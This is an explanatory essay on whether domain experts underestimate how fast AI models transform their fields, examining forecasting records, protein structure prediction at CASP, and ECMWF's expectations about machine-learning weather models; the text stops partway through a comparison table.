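# Why domain experts underestimate how fast foundation models transform their fields

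## Terms, and what counts as evidence that experts underestimated

In a number of well-known cases across several sciences, machine learning has advanced years faster than specialists in the field predicted. For example, in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top mathematics competition for high-school students. In a forecasting tournament three years earlier, domain experts had put the chance of that outcome at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments, had put it at 2.3%. Just before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had yet earned a score equivalent to gold.

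Misses like this one may show that the people who know a field best tend to underestimate how fast foundation models will transform it. Or a few memorable failures may get retold while the decent forecasts go unnoticed. Telling which is true requires care with the terms "foundation model" and "underestimate", because each can mean more than one thing.

### Foundation models and specialised models

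Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of their examples is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and others build task-specific models on top of it.

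A specialised model is also a large neural network, but its training data come from one field and it does one kind of task. Examples include AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the first AI weather models, such as GraphCast. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which seeks a definition regulators could use, gives weather data as an example of data too narrow to count as broad. The distinction is not always clear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, class the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, on the grounds that models covering many classes of molecule can be adapted to many tasks.

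Some of the most famous evidence that experts underestimate foundation models, including the protein and weather cases, comes from other kinds of models. It is relevant to the wider claim that experts underestimate large learned models in general. That claim is worth testing too, but readers interested only in language models should give these cases somewhat less weight.

Both kinds of model are neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training. In older software, a person writes the steps, such as rules of grammar or equations for moving air. A neural network starts without those steps. It consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the network receives an example, such as a sentence with one word hidden, and produces an answer. An algorithm compares that answer with the right one and adjusts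 the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights encode patterns that no programmer specified.

Deep learning took over a job that domain experts used to do. According to Bommasani and colleagues, even systems that learned from data still needed experts into the 2000s for hard tasks involving language or images. The experts wrote code that turned raw data into useful "features", and the systems learned from those. From about 2010, deep neural networks took in the raw data, such as the pixels of an image, and the features emerged in training. Sometimes whole abilities also emerge in training. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description in plain language, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so or expected that it would. Progress of this sort depends heavily on data and computing power, so a specialist's sense of how hard it is to work out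 the rules of a task may be a poor guide to its timing.

### Three grades of evidence

A domain expert is someone with research or professional standing in the field being forecast. The term fits the olympiad forecasts a little loosely, because the experts in that tournament studied threats to humanity, including AI, and were not necessarily mathematicians. To show that domain experts underestimated something, we need to know what they thought beforehand, and the records of that vary widely in quality.

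The best record is a dated forecast, meaning a probability or date that was written down before the outcome and that anyone can check. The olympiad figures meet this standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 80 superforecasters and 89 experts stopped updating their numbers on 31 October 2022, so nobody could revise them later as language models improved. It also describes the elicitation, which is the procedure for collecting, scoring and combining experts' judgements. The tournament's elicitation took four months and had four stages, with incentives both for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts made this way are probably more considered than an offhand estimate given to a journalist.

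The next kind of evidence is a published judgement that something is unlikely or far off. Its fixed date and wording make it very useful, but it doesn't include a number. A scientist who calls a result "unlikely" might mean a 30% chance or a 3% chance. If the result then arrives, the first would be an ordinary miss and the second a bad one. "Far off" is similarly vague about the number of years. How representative the quotation is also depends on who went looking for it and why.

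Surprise that experts recall afterwards is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because people are bad at remembering what they used to expect. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, showed this with President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the visits, students at two Israeli universities gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the visits, the researchers asked the same students, without warning, to reproduce their numbers. About three quarters of them generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was much weaker for events that had not happened.

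Because the students misremembered their forecasts, fewer outcomes seemed surprising in hindsight. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. But very few of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that this hinders learning, since a person who forgets having been wrong has little reason to forecast differently next time. *Hindsight bias*, an online essay on this research, therefore advises writing predictions down in advance.

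Experts may remember being less surprised than they were, or more. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews studies in which people show less of the bias after a bad outcome, because "I never could have seen it coming" clears them of blame. Other studies found the opposite. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. One proposed explanation is that people claim an outcome was unforeseeable when they felt in control of the situation, and claim they knew it all along when they were only watching. A researcher whose own method has just lost to a neural network could plausibly be in either position, so nobody can correct for the error.

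Expertise does not reliably reduce hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs discuss two meta-analyses. The earlier one linked expertise to less bias, but the later one, which had more studies and a tighter definition of expertise, found no relation. If half the people in a field recall being astonished by a result, that is still a good reason to read what the field's members wrote the year before.

### Scoring a forecast

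With a dated forecast in hand, the usual measure of how good it was is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau, where he was concerned that forecasters might shade their predictions to do well on whatever scale their superiors used. For a yes-or-no event, the common version is

score = (probability given − outcome)²

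where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so it runs from 0 to 2.) For the olympiad the arithmetic looks like this:

| Probability given to gold | Score if AI wins gold | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

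Since AI did win gold, the middle column applies, and a forecaster who had shrugged and said 50% beats both groups comfortably.

Brier squared the error so that forecasters would get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p.

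A forecasting score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19 on his 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one day from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, for a worse score of 0.42. The difference between the two scores is the evidence of skill. For AI, the natural comparison is trend extrapolation, a forecast that continues the recent rate of change, and experts ought to be more accurate than that.

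A score as bad as 0.84 shows very little on its own. If someone's probabilities are sound, events they rate at 8.6% should still happen about one time in twelve, and the olympiad may have been one of those times. Bias means erring consistently in the same direction, so detecting it takes a series of forecasts.

The same tournament included questions on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score models. Language models did better on all three than the participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the domain experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that occurred. If those are the chances of scores at least that high, and if these three outcomes and the earlier one were independent, the probability of all four is 0.086 × 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435, or about 0.2%, compared with 8.6% for the earlier outcome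 alone.

That figure overstates the case because the four outcomes were surely correlated. If language models improve faster than expected, they will tend to do so in olympiad mathematics and on the other tests together. If a single hidden cause determined all four outcomes, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, 8.6%. The true probability is somewhere between these two figures, so four misses about one technology in one tournament are stronger evidence than a single miss but much weaker evidence than four independent ones. Similar misses by different experts in different fields would be stronger evidence, provided nobody assembled them by searching for misses.

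These participants overestimated progress in green technology. The median expert expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to underestimate technology therefore does not explain their low AI forecasts.

### Capability and impact

All the AI outcomes so far are test results. A prediction of what a model will be able to do, usually a score by a date, is a capability forecast. A prediction of what will change in practice, such as output, jobs, success in the laboratory or deaths, is an impact forecast. An example of each:

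- Capability: AI models will answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in the FrontierMath benchmark correctly by 2027. (Experts gave this a 50% chance in a study that Bengio and colleagues cite.)
- Impact: the share of adults in rich countries who are in the labour force will fall by 2030.

Experts can underestimate what a model will be able to do without underestimating how fast it will change their field. A doctor might expect a model to take ten years to pass a licensing exam, and hospitals to take another ten to change how they work. If the model passes next year, the doctor was badly wrong about the exam but may still be right about hospitals. Bengio and colleagues call part of this difference an "evaluation gap". Benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is because the tests leave out much of what makes real tasks hard. Some scores are also inflated because the benchmark's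 questions were in the training data. A capability forecast can therefore turn out too low even when little has changed outside the test.

This matters because "transform their fields" is a claim about impact, while the forecasts that can already be checked are mostly about capability, since test scores come in quickly. The 2022 tournament also included questions about labour force participation and the share of American output that comes from software and information services, but those do not resolve until 2030.

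A conditional forecast, which estimates the probability of one outcome if another event happens, can connect the two. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon compress six years of progress into two. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Such questions help locate the source of a disagreement. If someone's estimate rises sharply under the condition, they mainly doubt that the capability will arrive. If it barely changes, they doubt that the capability would make much difference.

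## Protein structure prediction

Forecasts about protein structure prediction are unusually easy to check, because researchers have run a blind test of their methods every two years since 1994. In December 2018 one of the competitors, Mohammed AlQuraishi, published a forecast of when researchers might solve the problem. AlphaFold 2 arrived in 2020, earlier than he had forecast, and he then revisited his expectations.

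A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The sequence of amino acids determines the shape, and the protein's function depends heavily on it. Biologists can read sequences cheaply from DNA, but finding a shape by experiment is slow and sometimes fails. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence. Scientists had been attempting this for half a century, as Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recount in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

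### The blind test and its score

In the early 1990s researchers reported rapid progress that did not carry over into practical use. Some may have been "predicting" structures they already knew. To rule this out, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, their overview of the 2020 round. The organisers choose proteins whose structures experimenters are about to solve, or have solved but not released. They publish only the sequences, and teams normally have three weeks to submit models. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures, without knowing which team sent which model.

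The main score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". The assessors lay the model over the real structure and measure, for each amino acid, how far one particular carbon atom is from its true position. Then

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of those atoms within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a small atom. If 40% of the atoms are within 1 Å, 70% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the model scores 75.

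Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scores. A model that scores 20 is essentially random, one that scores 50 has the right overall fold, and one that scores 70 is accurate both globally and locally. Above 90, even the side chains that stick out from the main chain are mostly in place. Experimental structures contain errors too, so the CASP organisers count models above about 90 as competitive with experiment.

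### The pipeline before 2018

The easy targets in CASP are proteins with a relative whose structure is already in the public database. Predictors can use the relative as a template and adjust it. "Free modelling" targets have no detectable template, and for these the leading groups of the mid-2010s worked in stages:

1. Collect the sequences of related proteins from many organisms and line them up.
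2. Look for pairs of positions that mutate together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often requires a compensating change in the other, so evolution leaves a correlation known as an evolutionary coupling.
3. Turn the correlations into a contact map, a grid that records for each pair whether the two amino acids are within about 8 Å of each other.
4. Give the map to a separate folding program, such as Rosetta or I-TASSER, which searches for a three-dimensional shape that fits the contacts.

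The second stage was the weak point for years. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to vary together, even if they don't touch. From about 2010, statistical methods that considered all pairs at once began to separate direct from indirect correlations. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) trace the effect in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, their overview of the 2018 round. The share of predicted contacts that were correct had stalled at around 20%, but it reached 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, when several groups were using deep neural networks.

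DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, with the original AlphaFold, and won. For each pair of amino acids, its network predicted the probability of every range of distances between them, instead of only whether they were in contact. The program combined these probabilities into an energy function for that protein, in which more likely shapes had lower energy, and then adjusted the shape step by step to lower the energy to a minimum. This replaced the elaborate search in the last stage of the pipeline.

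According to AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, DeepMind's researchers began with more conventional folding methods and discovered halfway through the competition that simple gradient descent was enough. He thought the habit of predicting contacts and passing them to a complex folding algorithm was "so entrenched in the field" that most people, including DeepMind's team, had trouble seeing it as unnecessary. Anchoring on existing methods in this way could also lead experts in other sciences to expect advances later than they arrive.

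### The forecast of December 2018

AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold had made nearly two CASP rounds' worth of progress in one. Extrapolating from that pace, he wrote that the average GDT_TS would reach about 85 "perhaps in two CASPs, i.e. four years". He thought people could then call the problem solved for gross topology (the overall fold). Later in the post, he called something like a solution "conceivable within ~5 years".

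He saw "no real reason to believe" that the trend would hold without new conceptual breakthroughs. The rate of new experimental structures was not increasing, so waiting for more data would not help. DeepMind's entry into the field was also a one-time event, and the gain from its excellent engineering might not be repeated. He suspected that people had left the conference a little too optimistic.

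This is nearly a complete dated forecast. It has a score and a year but no probability, and it depends on a trend continuing, so nobody can compute a Brier score for it.

### The result, and what he had expected

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4. It produced the best model for 88 of 97 targets, according to AlQuraishi (2020), *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. The organisers, who counted 96 targets, found only four on which another group scored higher. When some readers on Twitter credited AlQuraishi with predicting AlphaFold 2's success, he replied that he "most certainly had not".

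Part of his account uses a different measure, the root-mean-square deviation, for which lower is better. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each atom's predicted and true positions.

| Expectation | Put in writing | Expected by | Outcome in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average GDT_TS of about 85, if the trend held | 2018 | 2022 | Median of 92.4 on all targets, about 85 on the hardest |
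| Median error of 4 Å | 2020, from memory | 2022 | 1.6 Å |
| GDT_TS above 90 for most targets | 2020, from memory | Late 2020s | Above 90 for about two thirds |
| Median error of 1.6 Å | 2020, from memory | End of the decade | 1.6 Å |

AlQuraishi's written forecast was more accurate than a comparison of his 85 with the actual 92.4 suggests. His 2018 trend line covered free-modelling targets, whereas 92.4 is the median for easy and hard targets together. On the hardest targets, the trend line that Kryshtafovych and colleagues drew through the best models of 2020 ends at about 85. So, on roughly the measure he was using, AlQuraishi predicted the right score but expected it two years later than it came.

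Simple extrapolation would have come closer to the date than AlQuraishi's forecast did. The best models for hard targets improved from a GDT_TS of around 40 in the 2016 round to a little over 60 in 2018. Another 20-point gain would have put them at about 80 in 2020, not far from the actual result. Few people would have trusted a trend based on two points after more than a decade of almost no progress, and AlQuraishi's reasons for caution were sensible, but they made his forecast less accurate.

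His larger error was about fine detail, which he had expected to take until the end of the decade, but the evidence for this error is weaker. He acknowledged that he had never written down his expectation about scores above 90, and the 4 Å figure is not in the 2018 post either. Hindsight bias may have distorted these memories, but it usually makes people think they expected an outcome, and he remembered not expecting this one.

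The 2018 post also partly supports him. He wrote that on a stricter version of the score, with the distance cutoffs halved, the field was much further from a solution. For drug design, which needs errors of around 1 Å where the drug binds, he was not sure there had been any detectable progress. So he did expect the details to come later than the overall fold, but the dates come only from his memory. That memory was already slightly inaccurate after two years. In 2020 he summarised his forecast as a median GDT_TS "between 70 and 90", when he had written a mean of about 85.

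His expectations fitted the rest of the field quite well. The runner-up in 2020 was about where he had expected the leaders to be in 2022. He mainly misjudged what one unusual team could do, but his forecast was still wrong, because when a problem gets solved depends on the fastest group.

AlQuraishi warned readers in 2020 that he had no right to represent such a large field, but there are signs that others were just as surprised. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors, recall an online meeting in August 2020 about the anonymous entries of "group 427", which turned out to be DeepMind. Another assessor, Nick Grishin, said that the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas's team had experimental data for a protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost a decade, so nobody could have copied the answer. They solved it readily with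 group 427's models. The episode is good evidence that the models were accurate and fair evidence that the assessors had not expected them, but it doesn't quantify what anyone had expected.

### What AlphaFold 2 did differently

AlphaFold 2 starts from the same evidence as earlier methods, a set of aligned sequences from related proteins, along with the structures of any known relatives. couteiral's *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), an essay by one of the reviewers of the AlphaFold 2 paper, outlines the published design. Together with the CASP14 accounts, it gives roughly this sequence:

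1. Earlier methods boiled the alignment down to statistics about pairs of positions. AlphaFold 2 feeds the aligned sequences themselves into the network, which can in principle pick up patterns involving three or more positions.
2. A part of the network called the Evoformer extracts the coevolutionary signal. It consists of two linked transformers, the kind of network used in language models, which exchange information and build up an internal representation of the structure.
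3. A second part, the structure module, converts that representation into three-dimensional coordinates. A smaller network supplies the angles of the side chains.
4. The program feeds the results back into the network and runs it again, so that later passes can correct earlier ones.

The training also changed. In the old pipeline, researchers trained a network to predict contacts or distances between residues, and a separate program did the folding. The predicted distances could contradict one another. For instance, a network might put residue A 4 Å from B and B 4 Å from C, but A 20 Å from C, which is geometrically impossible. The folding program then had to find a compromise. AlphaFold 2 is trained "end to end", so the training algorithm measures the error in the final structure and adjusts the weights in every stage to reduce it. This removed the handover between the network and the folding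 program, which AlQuraishi had called entrenched.

AlQuraishi had good reason to know about this idea, since he had built the first end-to-end network for protein structure. He recalled that much of the resistance to the network came from people who objected that it folded the protein directly, without searching through alternatives. It performed poorly at CASP13, partly because it did not use coevolution. Although he already had one of the main ingredients of the solution, he still thought high accuracy was about ten years away. He was well placed to judge which ideas were promising, but this told him little about how soon somebody would make them work.

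In 2020 he added that he "might have even said" an error of 1.6 Å was out of reach without physics-based simulation, which calculates the forces between atoms and follows their motion. This tentative memory would be weak evidence alone, but CASP's history shows that the belief was common. In 2008 the organisers added a category for refining rough models because they assumed that data-based methods had a limit and that atomic accuracy would require some form of physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote after the 2020 round that this assumption now looked incorrect. No refined model in that round came near the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 achieved directly.

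### What the field did see coming

Biologists were already using machine learning to predict protein structures before a technology company entered the field. Jinbo Xu, a structure-prediction researcher, led the group that developed the first major version of deep contact prediction. AlQuraishi calls Xu's 2016 paper the closest thing the field had to an "ImageNet moment", a reference to the image-recognition contest in which deep learning first beat older methods, in 2012. A few weeks before the CASP13 results, Xu posted a method that predicted distances, as AlphaFold did, and some competitors expected it to win.

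AlQuraishi thought that Xu's network, combined with the folding software from Yang Zhang's academic group, might have rivalled the first AlphaFold. But the groups were competing and kept their methods largely secret between rounds. A forecaster inside the field could therefore have known that deep learning was working without knowing how much several partial advances would achieve together.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of a single protein chain, which is only part of what people call protein folding. Separate problems include how the chain reaches that shape, how the shape moves, how it responds to binding partners, and how several proteins fit together. Lupas and colleagues called the program a first step towards solving these problems. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only small progress on protein complexes in the 2020 round.

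AlQuraishi made three new forecasts in the same 2020 post. He did not foresee DeepMind making comparable progress on the folding process in under five years, although he noted that the company had proved him wrong before. He expected little short-term effect on drug discovery, because most of the cost comes in later stages of development. He also thought that moving from single proteins to complexes would be easier than predicting single proteins had been. The first forecast has held up. More than five years later, couteiral reports that AlphaFold has not solved the folding process, and argues that sequence records may contain no trace of the order in which a chain folds.

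### Where the models stand in late 2026

Predicting the structure of single protein chains is largely a solved problem. The abstract of *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* (2025) reports that the teams at CASP16 in 2024 collectively missed none of the target folds, though they still had trouble with irregular regions and shape changes caused by neighbouring chains. DeepMind's public database holds nearly 215 million predicted structures, and a structure that might once have taken years now takes a few hours and costs a few dollars.

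CASP17's prediction season ran until 11 September 2026 (CASP, 2026), and its conference was held in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin won several first places, in categories that included single chains and protein complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their models. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so it doesn't show how much the state of the art has improved since 2024.

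Progress is more uneven in predicting how proteins bind to other molecules. AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, predicts binding to DNA and drugs, but couteiral considers its predictions much less trustworthy than those of AlphaFold 2. In one test, researchers took a protein that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket and replaced every amino acid in the pocket with the smallest one, which removes the side chains that anchor ATP. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still predicted ATP in the same position. They also placed it in the pocket when the researchers filled the space with bulky amino acids, even though the atoms then collided.

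couteiral's explanation is that a drug has no evolutionary history, so the coevolutionary signal behind AlphaFold's success is missing. IsoDDE, a newer system from DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases. On how proteins move between shapes, couteiral sees no real progress, despite models such as Microsoft's BioEmu that learn from physical simulations. One obstacle is that the subfield has no good test with reference data, which structure prediction has had since 1994.

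Protein design has moved faster. Designers can now check on a computer whether a proposed sequence is likely to fold as intended, and couteiral credits AlphaFold 2 with a roughly tenfold rise in the success rate of designed proteins within months. A first attempt at designing antibodies failed in 2023, and about two years later four companies had produced workable designs.

All these systems are specialised. Even AlphaFold 3, which handles many kinds of molecule, only predicts their structures. In 2026 general-purpose models entered the field, at first by using the specialised tools. Anthropic reported in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) that its Claude models designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 chosen targets, with 22% to 35% of individual designs succeeding. Claude did this by running open-source design and prediction models, with a computing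 budget of up to $10,000 per target, according to Anthropic's later post *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026).

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) described models that design new protein structures using only reasoning and ordinary code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences for those shapes and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound, according to ifeng's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a leading specialised design model, reported 19%, though from a different experiment. Success also varied by target, with 18 successful designs for one and only one for another, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*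 (2026).

An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs on MotifBench, a computational benchmark in which models build a protein around a fixed fragment. RFdiffusion succeeded with 27.8%, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower than RFdiffusion. OpenAI acknowledges that memorised data may have inflated some benchmark results and that its models are still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold 2 was built for.

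*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested twelve general-purpose coding agents on CASP16 targets and barred them from using other neural networks. With access to databases of sequences and structures, the best agent, running Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9, which means it usually got the overall fold roughly right. Without the databases it averaged 24.1, little better than chance. The agents approached AlphaFold 3 on targets with a close template, but scored less than half as much where no template existed. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang, 2026) argues that general models owe such successes to memory. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents at protein folding, though they reported this surprise only after seeing the results.

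## Weather forecasting

Many meteorologists regard the global forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the best in the world. Between 2019 and early 2021, ECMWF scientists produced slides, workshop reports and a ten-year plan about machine learning. They mostly expected neural networks to assist their physical model, not replace it. By the end of 2022, two technology companies had reported networks that beat that model on most measures.

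### How physical and learned models work

Numerical weather prediction uses the laws of physics to calculate future weather from present weather. Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021), in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, describe a process with roughly these steps:

1. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites supply millions of measurements a day, which still do not describe the complete state of the atmosphere.
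2. A procedure known as data assimilation fills the gaps. It combines the measurements with a physical model, allows for errors in both, and produces an estimate of the whole atmosphere on a grid. Meteorologists call this estimate the analysis.
3. Starting from the analysis, a supercomputer solves the equations for the motion, mass and energy of the air in every grid cell, one short time step after another. Approximate formulas stand in for anything smaller than a cell, such as individual clouds.
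4. Statistical corrections remove known biases and adapt the forecast to particular places.

Steady improvement in every step had made these forecasts very good. By 2021 meteorologists could predict a hurricane's track to within 150 km up to four days ahead.

The learned models of 2022 replace only the third step, the equations. They are trained on ERA5, a "reanalysis" that ECMWF produced by running its data assimilation over decades of old measurements to reconstruct past weather. ERA5 gives a complete map of the global atmosphere for each moment, including places where nobody was measuring.

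Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained *GraphCast*, Google DeepMind's weather model, on 39 years of ERA5 data. The model takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours after the second. Training reduces the squared error between the prediction and ERA5. Later in training, the model continues from its own predictions for up to twelve steps, or three days, so it also learns to reduce errors that build up. The network passes information between points on a mesh that covers the globe. The mesh has both short and very long links, so distant regions can affect each other within a few rounds.

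Training took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips, but the trained model produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one. ECMWF's 2025 review, *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, reports that an equivalent forecast from a physical model takes about 30 minutes on some 50 supercomputer nodes. It estimates that learned models reduce the energy needed to run a forecast by a factor of roughly 1,000.

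### What the specialists expected

Peter Dueben, who coordinated ECMWF's work on machine learning, had himself tried using a neural network in place of a weather model. In 2018 he and his colleague Peter Bauer published what ECMWF calls the first paper on replacing an entire medium-range model, which forecasts from a couple of days to a couple of weeks ahead. Their network predicted a single quantity, which traces the large highs and lows about 5.5 km up, on a coarse grid of 60 by 31 points.

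In September 2019, more than 100 scientists discussed machine-learning weather models at a workshop in Oxford. In *Will machine learning replace conventional weather prediction models?*, Dueben (2019) reported that opinions on whether these models would ever beat conventional ones ranged from "certainly-yes" to "I-will-bet-my-house-against-it". He wrote that he did not know the answer.

A year later Dueben was more definite. In his 2020 slides *Machine Learning for weather predictions at ECMWF*, he asked whether a pure neural network was the future and answered "Unlikely…", because the simulations were unstable, nobody knew how to increase their complexity, and only about 40 years of data were available. He gave the same answer specifically for medium-range prediction in his October 2020 slides *Machine Learning at the ECMWF*. There he described the instability as a change in the simulated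 weather's behaviour over long runs, with no clear way to enforce conservation laws.

Both sets of slides also showed a scale of possible outcomes for the next ten years, from machine learning having no long-term effect to machine learning replacing conventional models. Dueben noted that the uncertainty range was still very large. His "unlikely" was therefore a guess that he hedged at the time, and he gave no probability or date for it.

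His colleagues' published views were similar:

- Chantry, Christensen and colleagues, in *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Weather and Climate Modelling*, found it "currently difficult to envisage" learned models outperforming physical ones at medium range. Dueben was a co-author. They added that the Oxford participants who worked on high-performance computing were more optimistic, because chip makers were designing hardware for deep learning.
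- Bonavita, Arcucci and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Earth System Observation and Prediction*, summarised an October 2020 workshop with almost 400 participants. They called a network that replaces the full model an "enticing" idea but warned of the "curse of dimensionality": the more variables a system has, the more data it takes to cover its possible states.
- Schultz and colleagues thought it "not inconceivable" that numerical models would become obsolete one day, but wrote in February 2021 that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first.

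In January 2021 ECMWF published a ten-year roadmap for machine learning. The roadmap expressed the hope that by 2031 machine learning would be "fully integrated" into numerical weather prediction and would have improved many parts of the process. It planned for at least five applications in daily use by the end of 2023, and the candidates included checking observations, correcting biases and speeding up parts of the physical model. Forecasting with a neural network alone was one of about 25 research projects in the appendix. The roadmap set no dates for scientific breakthroughs, on the grounds that such dates would not be credible. It also said that domain scientists were "sometimes defensive" about machine learning and saw it as a threat.

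On the same day, ECMWF (2021) launched a general strategy. A central goal was to run its physical forecasts on a much finer grid, with cells three to four kilometres wide. Dueben later calculated that going from 9 km to 1 km takes 729 times the computing power, because the number of cells in each horizontal direction and the number of time steps all increase ninefold.

None of the published accounts of the 2019, 2020 and 2022 workshops reports a vote. The closest thing to a poll result concerns a meeting in November 2022. *ECMWF–ESA Workshop on Machine Learning for Earth Observation and Prediction*, by Bonavita and Schneider, reports that most participants thought machine learning would probably enter specific parts of the forecasting process, while others favoured replacing whole stages of it. About 120 people attended in person and some 700 had registered online, but the article does not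 say how the majority view was determined.

By then the evidence had begun to change. One working group's notes in ECMWF's *3rd Workshop on Machine Learning for Earth Observation and Prediction* (2022) list three new learned models and include the question "Will people still buy ECMWF forecast?" A few months later ECMWF reported that Matthew Chantry, one of its machine learning coordinators, "wouldn't rule out" machine learning having a major role in its forecasts in ten years if progress continued at the same pace, but it took on that role in about two years.

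### What became of each obstacle

In February 2022 Ryan Keisler, working alone and without an affiliation, published a network that beat the main American physical model. A week later a team at the chip maker NVIDIA released FourCastNet, the first to use ERA5's full resolution of about 28 km. In November the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu-Weather, the first model whose makers said it beat ECMWF's physical model on most variables. GraphCast followed on 24 December.

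A forecast model uses each output as its next input, so errors can grow until the simulated weather becomes unrealistic or the run crashes. In October 2020, a working group that Dueben co-chaired wrote in slides on ECMWF's website that such crashes are hard to fix in a "black box".

The new models mostly avoided this problem by taking fewer steps. GraphCast covers ten days in 40 steps of six hours, while ECMWF's physical model needs about 1,600 steps of nine minutes. Pangu-Weather combines networks trained for steps of different lengths, up to 24 hours. A physical model of similar resolution would become unstable with steps this long.

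Even some smaller networks were already stable. In *Toward Replacing Current NWP with Deep Learning Weather Prediction*, Durran, Weyn and colleagues (2022) presented one that ran freely for 195 days without any physical constraints. They also presented a one-year run.

In May 2024, Bonavita wrote in *Reflections on the 4th ESA-ECMWF Workshop on Machine Learning* that learned models still did not appear to respect conservation laws. The specialists were right about this limitation, but it did not prevent very accurate ten-day forecasts. It matters more for simulations of seasons or decades. The abstract of *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024) still described purely learned models as not stable enough for long runs, although ECMWF's 2025 review cites a later model that can run indefinitely.

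**Complexity.** Dueben had stressed that global physical models track about a billion numbers and show a "breath-taking level of complexity". Dueben (2023), in *Disruptive Changes in Weather and Climate Modelling*, put ECMWF's model at about nine billion. GraphCast is much smaller than that but far larger than his own early network:

| | Dueben and Bauer's network (2018) | GraphCast (2022) | ECMWF's physical model |
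|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the globe | 1,860 | 1.04 million | 6.6 million |
| Vertical levels | 1 | 37 | 137 |
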